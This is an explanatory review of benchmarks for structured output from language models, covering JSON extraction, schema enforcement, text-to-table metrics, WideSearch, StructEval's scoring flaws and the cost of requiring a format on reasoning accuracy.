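SOB's reviewers produced the gold answers by editing drafts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random samples suggested that about 3 percent of the Wikipedia records still had errors after this step, and the team corrected those it found. The gold answers may also keep some of the drafts' wording, in which case exact matching would favour Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model has the best score on meetings, but it is unknown whether the wording contributed to that result.

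For real business documents, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems and accepted a value if all the systems agreed on it. Reviewers settled the disagreements. This saves a lot of work, but if every system makes the same mistake, it goes into the answer key. For 169 scanned forms, a person checked every field. For very long lists, the team wrote the data first and then generated a document from it, so the answer key is correct by construction.

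STAGE-Eval, Ahn and colleagues' test set of 851 examples, also starts from data, here real spreadsheets. A language model writes a report around the spreadsheet's table and proposes a schema and a JSON object. A program then checks that every number and piece of text in the object appears in the table, and discards the example if any does not. The program does not check whether each value is in the right field, so a gold answer that gives an invoice's unit price as its total would pass, because the unit price is also in the table. The report includes the complete table, so extracting facts from it is probably easier than extracting them from ordinary prose.

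Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, had GPT-4o generate 995 JSON objects for five office tasks, such as reporting sick leave, and write an email for each one containing the same information. Human reviewers removed or corrected pairs that did not match. The benchmark excludes more deeply nested objects because the emails often left out important values from them, so even its hardest task is fairly simple.

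### Enforcing the schema does little for the values

When Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts with the providers' structured-output modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51 to 37 percent. Constrained decoding should have helped with long outputs, because it can block a stray comma.

Nearly all of this drop came from the résumé schema, which every provider rejected. It had produced 26 valid outputs without the structured mode and now produced none. For the other documents, the number of valid outputs fell only from 81 to 77, and the financial reports remained at zero. The effect on values was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements dropped from 86.9 to 70.0 percent, while GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6.2 to 51.0 percent. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a complicated grammar may leave a model with less capacity for the document, but their experiment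 did not test this. The results are from early 2026.

Singh and colleagues tried the same thing on SOB's meetings with three models. The last column is again value accuracy divided by schema compliance, which approximates the accuracy of the valid answers.

| Model | Schema compliance | Value accuracy | Accuracy of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
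| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

The valid answers were about as accurate with the schema enforced as without it. Value accuracy rose or fell mainly because the number of valid answers did. With only 115 meetings, differences of a point or two could be chance.

On STAGE-Eval, constrained decoding with XGrammar raised Qwen3-4B's schema compliance from 92.1 to 95.2 percent but lowered its value accuracy from 69.1 to 66.9 percent. The comparison covers the 798 schemas that XGrammar could handle.

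LLMStructBench shows where the errors go. Tenckhoff and colleagues ran 22 open models and GPT-4o, first with the schema and an example only in the prompt, and then with the software enforcing the schema as well. These are the totals across all the models:

| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct objects | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
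| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement almost eliminated failed outputs and more than halved omissions, but wrong values and extra fields rose by 46 percent. Some of the new errors must come from outputs that failed without enforcement and so had no values to count. Others are probably values the model invented for fields it would otherwise have omitted. If a field is required and the schema does not allow `null`, the model must write a value even when it has not found one. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing `null` for any fact that the source may lack.

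Training a model on good examples improved value accuracy more. After Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,560 examples made the same way as STAGE-Eval, its value accuracy on that test rose from 68.8 to 90.7 percent. On 194 documents from LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, however, training raised the share of answers that met the schema from 78.0 to 84.9 percent but lowered the share of correct values from 39.1 to 34.5 percent. The model had evidently learned the structure of such answers better than it had learned to read unfamiliar documents.

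## Text-to-table benchmarks: scoring generated tables cell by cell

In a text-to-table benchmark, the model reads a text and writes its facts into a table. It often has to infer which rows and columns the table needs, whereas a JSON benchmark provides a schema that names every field. *Text-to-Table* (Wu, Zhang and Li, 2021) introduced the task. One of its texts reports a basketball game between the Boston Celtics and the New York Knicks. The expected output is a table of team statistics and a second table with a row for each player and columns for points, rebounds, assists and steals. The model receives no list of these headings but learns them from thousands of texts paired with finished tables.

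### Datasets made by reversal

Writing pairs of texts and tables by hand is expensive, so Wu and colleagues reused four datasets built for the opposite task, table-to-text, in which a model describes a table in prose. They made the prose the input and the table the output.

| Dataset | Text | Average length of text | Table | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotoWire | report of a basketball game | 351 tokens | teams, and players (about 7 rows and 9 columns) | 3,400 |
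| E2E | description of a restaurant | 25 tokens | 2 columns | 42,100 |
| WikiTableText | short description from Wikipedia | 20 tokens | 2 columns | 10,000 |
| WikiBio | opening of a Wikipedia biography | 122 tokens | 2 columns | 582,700 |

People who describe a table rarely cover all of it. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) gives an example of a description that omits useful facts from its table and adds others that the table lacks. When a table-to-text dataset is reversed to make a text-to-table benchmark, every fact the writer left out becomes a gold cell that the model cannot fill from the text.

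Wu and colleagues therefore deleted any table content that did not appear in the text. Even so, they could match words in the text to only 85 percent of cells in E2E, 74 percent in WikiTableText and 69 percent in WikiBio. Some of the unmatched cells require inference. If a report says that the Nets led 31–14 after the first quarter, a reader can work out that the Wizards had 14 points. Other cells may have no support in the text.

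An example in *Struc-Bench* (Tang, Zong and colleagues, 2023) shows how a gold-table cell that the text doesn't support can remain after filtering. The text reports the Atlanta Hawks' 95–88 win over the Orlando Magic, and the gold table gives the Magic 21 points in the fourth quarter. The text has no quarter scores, but it does give 21 as Nikola Vucevic's points total. A filter that looks for the number anywhere in the text would therefore keep the cell, and a model that correctly leaves it empty would lose credit.

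### Header scores and cell scores

Wu and colleagues score headers and cells separately. A header is correct if the gold table has the same one. A cell is correct only if its content, its row header and its column header all match. They ignore empty cells and the order of rows and columns. For each table, they calculate precision and recall over the cells, as LlamaIndex's ExtractBench does for JSON values, and combine them:

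**F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)**

F1 is a kind of average that stays low if either precision or recall is low. The header scores work the same way.

Suppose a report gives three statistics for each of three players. This is the gold table:

| Player | Points | Rebounds | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Chloe | 27 | 4 | 8 |

The model calls the rebounds column "Boards", a common name for rebounds, and gets Ben's points wrong:

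| Player | Points | Boards | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Chloe | 27 | 4 | 8 |

All three row headers match, and so do two of the three column headers. Four of the nine cells fail. Ben's points are wrong, and the three cells under "Boards" have no matching column header. Precision and recall are both 5/9, so the cell F1 is 0.56. With the original heading, F1 would have been 8/9, or 0.89. The renamed column lowers F1 three times as much as the wrong number does, although every value in the column is right.

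Wu and colleagues also use two softer comparisons. chrF measures how many short runs of characters two strings share, and BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close their meanings are. With either one, a cell's score is its header similarity multiplied by its content similarity. If BERTScore rated "Boards" and "Rebounds" as 0.8 alike, the three rebounds cells would score 0.8 each, and the total would rise from 5 to 7.4 out of 9. As with SOB's overlap score, though, a wrong number can get partial credit. For example, 20 and 22 share a digit.

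Cell F1 depends heavily on how cells are matched. On WikiTableText, the same outputs scored 59.1 percent with exact matching and 80.7 percent with BERTScore. With exact matching, a small trained model scored 69.0 percent on WikiBio, 82.5 percent on RotoWire's player tables and 97.9 percent on E2E, where the tables draw on a limited set of values.

General-purpose models did much worse when Tang and colleagues tested them in 2023. Human annotators found that only 9 percent of GPT-4's tables and 3 percent of GPT-3.5's were fully accurate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model that Tang's team trained on the benchmark's training data beat GPT-4 on every measure for basketball reports, probably in part because that data showed which headings the gold tables use.

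### Metrics that tolerate other layouts

*Struc-Bench*, which also includes tables in HTML and LaTeX, has two scores of its own. For the P-Score, GPT-3.5 compares the two tables and rates their content and format out of 10. It does this twice, with the tables in a different order, and the score is the average. The H-Score uses hand-written rules to clean up both tables, then measures how similar their text is. Five students rated 200 outputs, and on content their ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the P-Score and 0.11 with the H-Score.

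Later metrics try to separate a real mistake from a harmless difference in layout. Ramu, Garimella and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Is This a Bad Table?*, propose TabEval, which works on sentences:

1. A language model turns each table into short statements, such as "Ben had 12 boards".
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares these with statements from the gold table.
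3. The score reflects how many of the statements support each other.

Renaming the column should not lower the TabEval score, because "Ben had 12 boards" implies "Ben had 12 rebounds". TabEval is weaker on numbers. In one test, it scored an altered copy of a company's debt table 93 out of 100, even though the copy had 2016 instead of 2014 in a column heading, false amounts in place of three zeros, and no totals.

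That test comes from Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *TABXEVAL*, whose own metric aligns the tables before comparing them:

1. A program pairs rows and columns that match exactly.
2. A language model pairs the rest, allowing for synonyms, abbreviations and tables with rows and columns swapped. It would pair "Boards" with "Rebounds".
3. The model compares the paired cells and records differences in type, unit and size.
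4. A formula multiplies each error by weights for its kind and for the part of the table it affects, then adds up the results.

Pancholi and colleagues work through an example with a film table of five rows and five columns. A perfect copy would have an error of 0.

| Error | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| One missing row | 0.9 × 1 × 1/5 | 0.18 |
| One extra column, for directors | 1 × 0.9 × 1/5 | 0.18 |
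| A release date that is two days late | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/25 × 0.36 | 0.01 |

The last factor, 0.36, depends on how far the value is from the right one. With these weights, the wrong date counts for about a twentieth as much as the extra column, even if everything in that column is true. Giving Ben 20 points instead of 22 would add less than 0.01. Users can change the weights, and Pancholi and colleagues suggest giving numbers more weight in financial tables.

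Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TABREX*, do without a gold table and compare the output with the source text:

1. A language model breaks the text into facts with a subject, a property and a value, such as (Ben, rebounds, 12).
2. Fixed rules turn every non-empty cell into a fact of the same form, using its row and column headers.
3. A program pairs facts with the same subject and property, and a language model pairs the remainder.
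4. The score adds penalties for missing, extra and wrong facts, with adjustable weights.

This avoids the problem of gold cells whose values are missing from the text, like the Magic's 21 points. But the extracted facts now serve as the answer key, so any fact the language model misreads in the first step leads to a wrong mark. A sensible table that leaves out a minor remark may also lose points.

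### Agreement with human rankings

Researchers test these metrics by having people rank several versions of a table from best to worst and comparing that order with the metric's. The figures below are Spearman correlations, as in the audit of BIRD. The first two tests use copies of a gold table with deliberate changes, and the third uses tables that models wrote from real texts. ROUGE-L is an older measure of overlap in wording.

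| Metric | Pancholi and colleagues, altered copies | Anvekar and colleagues, altered copies | Anvekar and colleagues, models' own tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.18 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| P-Score | 0.30 | 0.49 | not tested |
| TabEval | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| TabXEval | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| TabReX | not yet published | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The third test matters most because it is closest to how a benchmark would use the metrics. TabXEval fell from 0.80 to 0.24 on this test, below ROUGE-L. An altered copy is a gold table with a few known faults, while a model's own table may differ from the gold table in its headings, layout and choice of facts at once. TabReX did best, at 0.39, but that is still a weak basis for ranking models whose tables are of similar quality.

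These tests also favour the newer metrics somewhat. Pancholi and colleagues told the human rankers to look first for missing columns, then extra columns, then missing rows, which is close to how TabXEval weights errors. Anvekar and colleagues used the same list. The two papers share authors, and some of the annotators were authors. Ramu and colleagues found that TabEval agreed with people better than earlier metrics did on four datasets, so the result seems to depend on who designs the test.

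*Structuring the Unstructured* (2025), a review of the field, compares each generated cell with the gold table and checks the source text only when the gold table has no corresponding information. This avoids penalizing a true fact that the gold table omits. Numbers must match exactly, but text only has to have the same meaning.

### arXiv2Table: choosing the columns

Researchers often summarise a field in a table with one row per paper and columns such as method or dataset. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) built the arXiv2Table benchmark from 1,957 such tables in computer science papers. Together, the tables cover 7,158 papers. The model has to decide which papers belong in the table, which columns to use, and what goes in each cell.

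The original captions made poor instructions because some were too vague, such as "Performance comparison of different approaches", and others gave away column names. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite them as requests, such as one for a table comparing knowledge-editing methods on question-answering datasets. The share of tables whose instructions contained a word from the column names fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. They also added papers on similar subjects that trained annotators had confirmed did not belong in the table.

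Because a model may choose different headings from the original authors, the validator asks questions instead of matching cells:

1. GPT-4o writes yes-or-no questions from the gold table. Some ask about a column, some about a single value, and some about how two values compare. For the basketball table, these might be whether it covers rebounds, whether Ben had 12, and whether Chloe scored more than Ben.
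2. GPT-4o answers them using only the model's table. The share of "yes" answers is the recall.
3. The validator then reverses the process, with questions from the model's table and answers from the gold table, to obtain the precision.

The next table compares three methods, all using GPT-4o. The first puts all the papers into one prompt. The second makes a small table for each paper and merges them. The third, which Wang and colleagues developed, summarises the papers, goes through them in groups of four, and revises the table over five rounds.

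| | One prompt | Merged tables | Repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of papers, F1 | 57.2% | 68.6% | 73.0% |
| Columns, recall | 43.2% | 68.0% | 59.4% |
| Columns, precision | 35.8% | 34.2% | 51.5% |
| Single values, F1 | 39.2% | 37.2% | 54.5% |
| Pairs of values, F1 | 31.6% | 24.6% | 50.3% |

Merging finds the most gold columns because it produces so many columns, which also lowers its precision. Comparisons between values were the hardest part for every method. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o with repeated revision, scoring 58.3 percent on single values and 53.5 percent on pairs, but it ran on only part of the benchmark. All of these models are now old.

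When people answered 300 of the questions for each method, they agreed with GPT-4o at least 97 percent of the time, so the questions reliably measure overlap with the gold table. That overlap may not be the right goal, though, because each gold table reflects one set of authors' choices. If a model adds a useful column that those authors left out, its precision falls.

### WideSearch: filling a table from the web

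*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) specifies the columns but requires far larger tables. In each of its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, an agent searches the web to fill in a table. One task asks for the date, tour, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, and its gold table has 533 rows. The English tasks need about 940 values on average and the Chinese ones about 2,000.

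1. The validator parses the table. If this fails, or if the headings do not correspond to the required ones, the score is zero.
2. It matches the rows by a key, which is a column or set of columns that identifies each row, such as the date of a concert. A language model pairs keys with different wording.
3. It compares the cells by a rule for each column. Dates, numbers and web links have their own rules, some text must match exactly, and a model judge decides on names that can vary, such as venues.
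4. It calculates an F1 for single cells, an F1 for whole rows, and the success rate, which is the share of tables without any error.

OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026) describes a failed run whose cell and row scores are far apart. The task was to list the abortion clinics near an address in Fresno, California, in a table with five columns. The gold table has 6 rows and so 30 cells. The model found three of the clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one, so 14 of its 15 cells were right. Its cell precision was 14/15 and its recall 14/30, which gives an F1 of 62.2 percent. Two of its three rows were fully correct, for a row F1 of 44.4 percent, and the table as a whole failed.

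OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, also has the newest scores, from August 2026. The human figures come from ten people who each worked alone on two tasks, using any tools they liked.

| | Cell F1 | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|
| o3, several agents, 2025 | 57.3% | 5.1% |
| One person, 2025 | 82.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 68.2% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, August 2026 | 77.1% | 20.0% |
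| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 83.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 84.0% | 21.0% |

The best models are now about level with one person working alone. The comparison is rough because the human result comes from 20 tasks and the two GPT-5.6 results from 100 each. All four 2026 models used Perplexity's search engine, with up to 25 rounds of searching, and could read only excerpts from the results. Scores also depend on the search engine, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cell F1 was as low as 77.4 percent with another one. The questions are public, and OpenRouter warns that memorised answers could inflate the scores over time.

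The success rate is a very strict measure for large tables. If a model got each cell right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a 1,000-cell table without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 84 percent accuracy, a perfect table would be practically impossible. Since GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21 percent of its tables without an error, its errors must be concentrated in certain tables.

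Agent systems built for such work have not scored higher on cells. *SearchOS-V1* (July 2026), which uses a team of cooperating agents, reports a cell F1 of 76.9 percent and a row F1 of 59.7 percent, only about two points above a single agent. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a harder benchmark, combines large tables with questions that take several steps of reasoning, and agents completed an average of 2.39 percent of its tasks.

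### Why the automatic check is weaker than for code, SQL or JSON

A plain-text table cannot be executed and has no schema as detailed as JSON's, so a validator can check little beyond row lengths and headings before it compares the values. These checks can miss errors. In one of Wu and colleagues' RotoWire outputs, the model skipped a column in Rajon Rondo's row, which put his 7 points under personal fouls and his 8 rebounds under points. Their clean-up step adds empty cells to the end of short rows, which makes such a row look well formed.

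Scoring depends almost entirely on comparing the generated table with a gold table or the source text, but the same facts can make many different tables. A model can swap rows and columns, put month and year in one column or two, or write a unit in the heading instead of the cells. One test table in Pancholi and colleagues' study lists greyhound records by distance in yards, and an altered copy gives the distances in metres. A cell-by-cell comparison marks every distance in the copy as wrong. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the best way to tabulate a given set of facts. Without an agreed best layout, a gold table is only one of several acceptable ones.

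The newer metrics use a language model to recognise equivalent layouts, so their scores depend on that model. TabXEval's correlation with the human rankings was 0.44 with GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, it was 0.30, no better than the P-Score's. Execution accuracy for SQL does not have this problem, because running the same queries on the same database gives the same result.

Fixed headings, a key for each row and a rule for each column remove much of this uncertainty. With these restrictions, a table is close to a JSON array of objects with known fields, and the model no longer has to decide what the table should contain. WideSearch's automatic marks agreed with those of human experts about 98 percent of the time, whichever of four judge models Wong and colleagues used. Agreement was high partly because they revised any task on which the automatic and human marks differed too much.

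## StructEval: eighteen formats, some judged by how they look

A program can check a table by comparing its cells with a reference, but a web page or diagram has to be rendered as an image before it can be judged. StructEval covers 18 formats of both kinds. For the visual ones, its validator renders the code, and a vision model checks the image against a list of questions.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *StructEval* (2025), and a revised version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The project began at the University of Waterloo in Canada. *StructEval* (2024) is an unrelated method for testing models with the same name.

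### Formats and tasks

| Group | Formats |
|---|---|
| Data | JSON, XML, YAML, TOML, CSV |
| Web pages | HTML, and three frameworks for building pages: React, Vue, Angular |
| Documents | Markdown, LaTeX, Typst |
| Drawings, diagrams and charts | SVG, Canvas, TikZ, Mermaid, Matplotlib, Vega |

The text part of the benchmark covers the five data formats, and the rendered part covers the other 13. In a generation task, the model writes the output from a description. In a conversion task, it rewrites content from one format into another, such as JSON into YAML.

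| | Generation | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text formats | 5 task types, 250 examples | 14 task types, 700 examples |
| Rendered formats | 13 task types, 650 examples | 12 task types, 435 examples |

A language model drafted the tasks and their scoring rules. Annotators then corrected the drafts, and a separate reviewer checked each one.

### Scoring a JSON object

One generation task asks for JSON describing a made-up scientific article. The object needs a title, a list of exactly two authors with names and affiliations, a publication year as an integer, and a list of keywords. Suppose a model writes this:

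```json
{
  "title": "Sleep in captive octopuses",
  "authors": [
    {"name": "Ana Ruiz", "affiliation": "Porto"},
    {"name": "Ben Cole", "affiliation": "Leeds"},
    {"name": "Chloe Park", "affiliation": "Oslo"}
  ],
  "publication": {"year": "last spring"},
  "keywords": ["sleep", "octopus"]
}
```

The validator first parses the output, scoring 1 if it parses and 0 if it doesn't. It then checks for a list of required paths, similar to the paths to leaf values in SOB.

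| Required path | Found? |
|---|---|
| `title` | yes |
| `authors[0].name` | yes |
| `authors[1].affiliation` | yes |
| `publication.year` | yes |
| `keywords[2]` | no |

The final score for a text format is

**score = 0.2 × parses + 0.8 × share of required paths found**

Here that is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.84. The object breaks two of the stated rules, because it has three authors and its year is not an integer, but neither violation lowers the score. It loses points only for lacking a third keyword, which the task did not require. A JSON Schema could have caught both violations.

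Jiang and colleagues say the matching covers values as well as field names, but every rule type they list tests only whether a field, column or attribute exists. If no rule checks values, a model could change an invoice's total from 500 to 5,000 while converting it from JSON to YAML and still get full marks.

### Scoring a web page

A rendered task asks for an HTML page with a travel itinerary. It needs a centred heading, "Trip Summary", and a table with three rows and two columns. The second row must have the class `highlight`, and a button at the bottom must read "Export PDF". The validator checks the page in three steps:

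1. It renders the page, for a score of 1 if this works and 0 if it fails.
2. It searches the code for four strings: `Trip Summary`, `highlight`, `<h1>` and `Export PDF`.
3. It gives the picture to GPT-4.1 mini with four questions and their expected answers. For each one, GPT-4.1 mini decides whether the picture supports the answer, and returns null if it cannot tell.

The questions count for most of the score:

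**score = 0.2 × renders + 0.1 × share of strings found + 0.7 × share of answers confirmed**

The next table applies this to a flawless page and to one with four rows in its table.

| Question | Expected answer | Flawless page | Page with four rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the heading say? | Trip Summary | confirmed | confirmed |
| How many rows are in the table? | 3 | confirmed | not confirmed |
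| Which class does the second row have? | highlight | cannot tell | cannot tell |
| What does the button say? | Export PDF | confirmed | confirmed |
| **Score** | | **0.825** | **0.65** |

A class is a label in the code that tells the browser how to style an element, and it does not appear on the page. If GPT-4.1 mini follows its instructions, it returns null for that question, and even a flawless page loses 17.5 points out of 100. The string search can also penalise correct HTML. A model might centre the heading by writing `<h1 style="text-align:center">`, which does not contain the exact string `<h1>`.

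For the journal version, Jiang and colleagues had people review 397 of these questions. The reviewers judged 353 to be fair, meaning that a vision model could reasonably answer them from the picture alone. Most of the other 44 asked about things the picture does not show, such as exact numbers or how a button behaves. GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 98.3 percent of the fair questions and 13.6 percent of the unfair ones. The vision model therefore seems reliable on fair questions, but about one question in nine is unfair. If it gives no credit on any of those, rendered outputs lose about 8 points on average, however good they are.

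Code that does not render can score at most 10 points, because there is no image to ask questions about. On Typst, a language for typesetting documents, four of the twelve models scored between 9.92 and 9.98. Their code must have contained nearly every required string, and almost certainly none of their 50 documents rendered. A document with one misplaced bracket can score the same as one that is badly broken.

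### Results for twelve models

Jiang and colleagues tested six commercial and six open models, giving each model one attempt per task and no worked examples. The models had to put their answers between an opening and a closing marker, and a mistake in the markers could spoil a good answer. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, often garbled the closing marker when it converted TOML to YAML, which lowered its score considerably.

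| Model | Text, generation | Text, conversion | Rendered, generation | Rendered, conversion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.52 | 73.95 | 65.39 | 73.20 | 76.02 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.57 | 75.63 | 64.30 | 70.04 | 75.64 |
| o1-mini | 88.12 | 81.82 | 61.98 | 70.40 | 75.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, best open model | 64.95 | 81.13 | 57.00 | 65.08 | 67.04 |
| Mean of the six commercial models | 85.4 | 75.6 | 60.7 | 68.1 | 72.5 |
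| Mean of the six open models | 55.4 | 61.7 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 56.2 |

The abstract cites o1-mini's 75.58 as an example of the state of the art, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini scored slightly higher. The best open model was about 9 points behind GPT-4o, and the open models as a group were 16 points behind the commercial ones. All six open models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the gap may reflect size more than openness.

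The overall average weights its four columns equally, although the first has only five task types. One of those five is writing TOML, a configuration file format, so it makes up a twentieth of the average. Commercial models averaged 75.8 on this task and open models 8.6, which accounts for about 3 of the 16 points between the two groups overall.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that generation is harder than conversion holds for the rendered formats but not consistently for text. When the output was text, the commercial models scored about 10 points higher on generation than on conversion. The open models scored lower on generating text only because of TOML. Without that task, they averaged 67 on generation and 62 on conversion.

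The two kinds of task also ask for different formats. No conversion task requires TOML, Mermaid, Typst or SVG as the output, and these are among the hardest formats to generate. When both kinds ask for the same format, neither is always easier for GPT-4o. It scored 99.2 writing HTML from a description and between 90.6 and 95.4 converting other formats to HTML, but it scored 74.7 writing React from a description and 88.3 converting HTML to React.

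Both groups of models scored lower on rendered formats than on text. Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring, since a rendered output can lose points on unfair questions, while a text output gets full marks for having the right fields.

### Formats near the ceiling

The averages conceal large differences between formats. GPT-4o scored above 95 on 14 of the 44 task types and below 50 on 12. These are the best scores that any of the twelve models achieved on some of the easiest and hardest tasks:

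| Near the ceiling | Best score | Far below it | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description to CSV | 100 | Description to Typst | 45.3 |
| JSON to YAML | 100 | Description to Mermaid | 43.5 |
| YAML to JSON | 100 | Matplotlib to TikZ | 42.5 |
| Description to HTML | 99.4 | Markdown to Vue | 37.6 |
| Description to JSON | 99.4 | CSV to XML | 29.6 |

Mermaid turns text descriptions into diagrams such as flowcharts. TikZ draws figures inside LaTeX documents, and Matplotlib draws charts from Python code. These formats are less common than JSON or HTML, so models have probably seen fewer examples of them in training.

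XML is common, so rarity doesn't explain the low scores on it. On converting JSON to XML, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored exactly 69.76. On TOML to YAML, all six commercial models scored exactly 97.36. Different models would be unlikely to lose exactly the same number of points through their own mistakes. More likely, some required paths do not match any normal answer.

One possible cause is in the instructions for drafting the conversion tasks. In XML, a value can be an attribute inside a tag, as in `<book id="7">`, and JSON has no direct equivalent. The instructions required the drafting model to put `@` before the name of any attribute and to leave this rule implicit in the paths. A tested model that reasonably wrote `"id"` instead of `"@id"` would then lose the point. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 mini scored 38.7 on XML to JSON but 100 on YAML to JSON.

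### The claim that AI fails one time in four

In March 2026, the University of Waterloo publicised the study under two headlines, *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* and *Structured outputs only 75% accurate*. According to the first article, the most advanced models reached "only about 75 per cent accuracy" and open models reached about 65 per cent.

An average of partial scores can't be converted into a failure rate, and Jiang and colleagues did not report how many outputs were fully correct. A model that averages 75 points on 100 tasks might have given 75 perfect answers and 25 that scored zero, or 100 answers that each lost a quarter of the points. The share of answers with a mistake could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent, or below 25 percent if some of the rules reject correct answers.

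The two numbers can differ widely on benchmarks that report both. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can turn images into JSON that follows a schema. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met the schema nearly 98 percent of the time and got more than 70 percent of the fields right. No model got every field right in more than 20 percent of its answers, even with tolerant matching. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap on SOB's Wikipedia passages, where GPT-5.4 had a value accuracy of 82.5 percent but got only 48.6 percent of objects fully correct. For a user who needs the whole object to be right, "one in four" may be too optimistic.

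For many common tasks, though, the average score is much too pessimistic. GPT-4o scores about 99 when asked for a JSON object or a simple web page but 36 for a Mermaid diagram, so an average is a poor guide to its performance on either kind of task.

The article also presents the study as a test of the structured-output features that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer. But Jiang and colleagues describe asking for each format in an ordinary prompt, with no schema enforcement, and they tested no Anthropic model. The term "coding tools" is misleading too, because coding agents can run their code, read the error message and try again, which would catch many of the Typst and Mermaid files that failed to render. The article quotes Jiang as saying that models struggle with "image, video, or website generation", but the benchmark has no video tasks, and its website tasks cover only static pages,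 without animation or working buttons.

The models were also old by the time of the headlines. The newest commercial one, GPT-4.1 mini, had come out almost a year earlier, in April 2025. Nobody seems to have published StructEval scores for any model released in 2026, so the best score current models can reach is unknown.

The closest newer evidence, *VectorGym* (March 2026), covers only SVG, a format that describes drawings as code. GPT-5.1 did best at drawing from a text description, scoring 93.00 with a vision-model judge but only 70.68 on the benchmark's overall score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.92 overall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.19. The best SVG score in StructEval was 58.7, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and formulas, so the difference doesn't measure progress. GPT-5.1's two scores also show how much a result for visual output depends on how it is measured.

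*VectorGym* scores edits to an existing drawing by combining the judge's rating with three measures of how closely the result resembles the target image. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.71, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.07, and an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained specifically for these tasks, scored 82.81.

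## Whether requiring a format lowers the quality of the answer

Every benchmark described so far requires a format, so a low score can reflect the format as well as the skill. A model may solve a maths problem in ordinary prose but get it wrong when it has to put the solution in a JSON object. The difference is the format cost, which Lee and colleagues call the format tax:

**format cost = accuracy with a free-form answer − accuracy with a required format**

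If a model solves 80 of 100 problems in prose and 74 in JSON, requiring JSON lowers its score by 6 points. Requiring a format can also raise the score. The effect can differ between models, so a benchmark that requires JSON may rank them differently from one that accepts prose.

Requiring a format can affect the answer in two ways. Asking for the format in the prompt may change how the model works on the problem, and constrained decoding may then block tokens the model would otherwise have chosen. These effects can be separated by running the model once in prose, once with the format only requested, and once with the format also enforced. The drop in quality from the first run to the second is the effect of the request, and any further drop in the third is the effect of constrained decoding. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether these effects are real and which is larger.

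### Losses in reasoning, gains in classification

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems; joining the last letter of each name in a list; and tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. The structured replies had two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Because small changes in wording can change a score, they averaged each score over nine prompts. They also had Claude 3 Haiku extract the final answer from each reply, so that formatting mistakes would not count as wrong answers.

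These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Prose | Asked for JSON | Asked for JSON with stated fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON without stating the fields lowered scores only slightly, except for Llama, but stating the fields lowered the scores of three of the four models by more than 25 points. The drop for Claude 3 Haiku is hard to interpret because its score varied widely between prompts and about 60 percent of its JSON replies did not parse. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no parsing errors and still lost 27 points.

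On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly in JSON mode because every reply put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from left to right, so it had to answer before it had reasoned at all.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode usually did about as well as prose and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better with JSON mode when choosing one of 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

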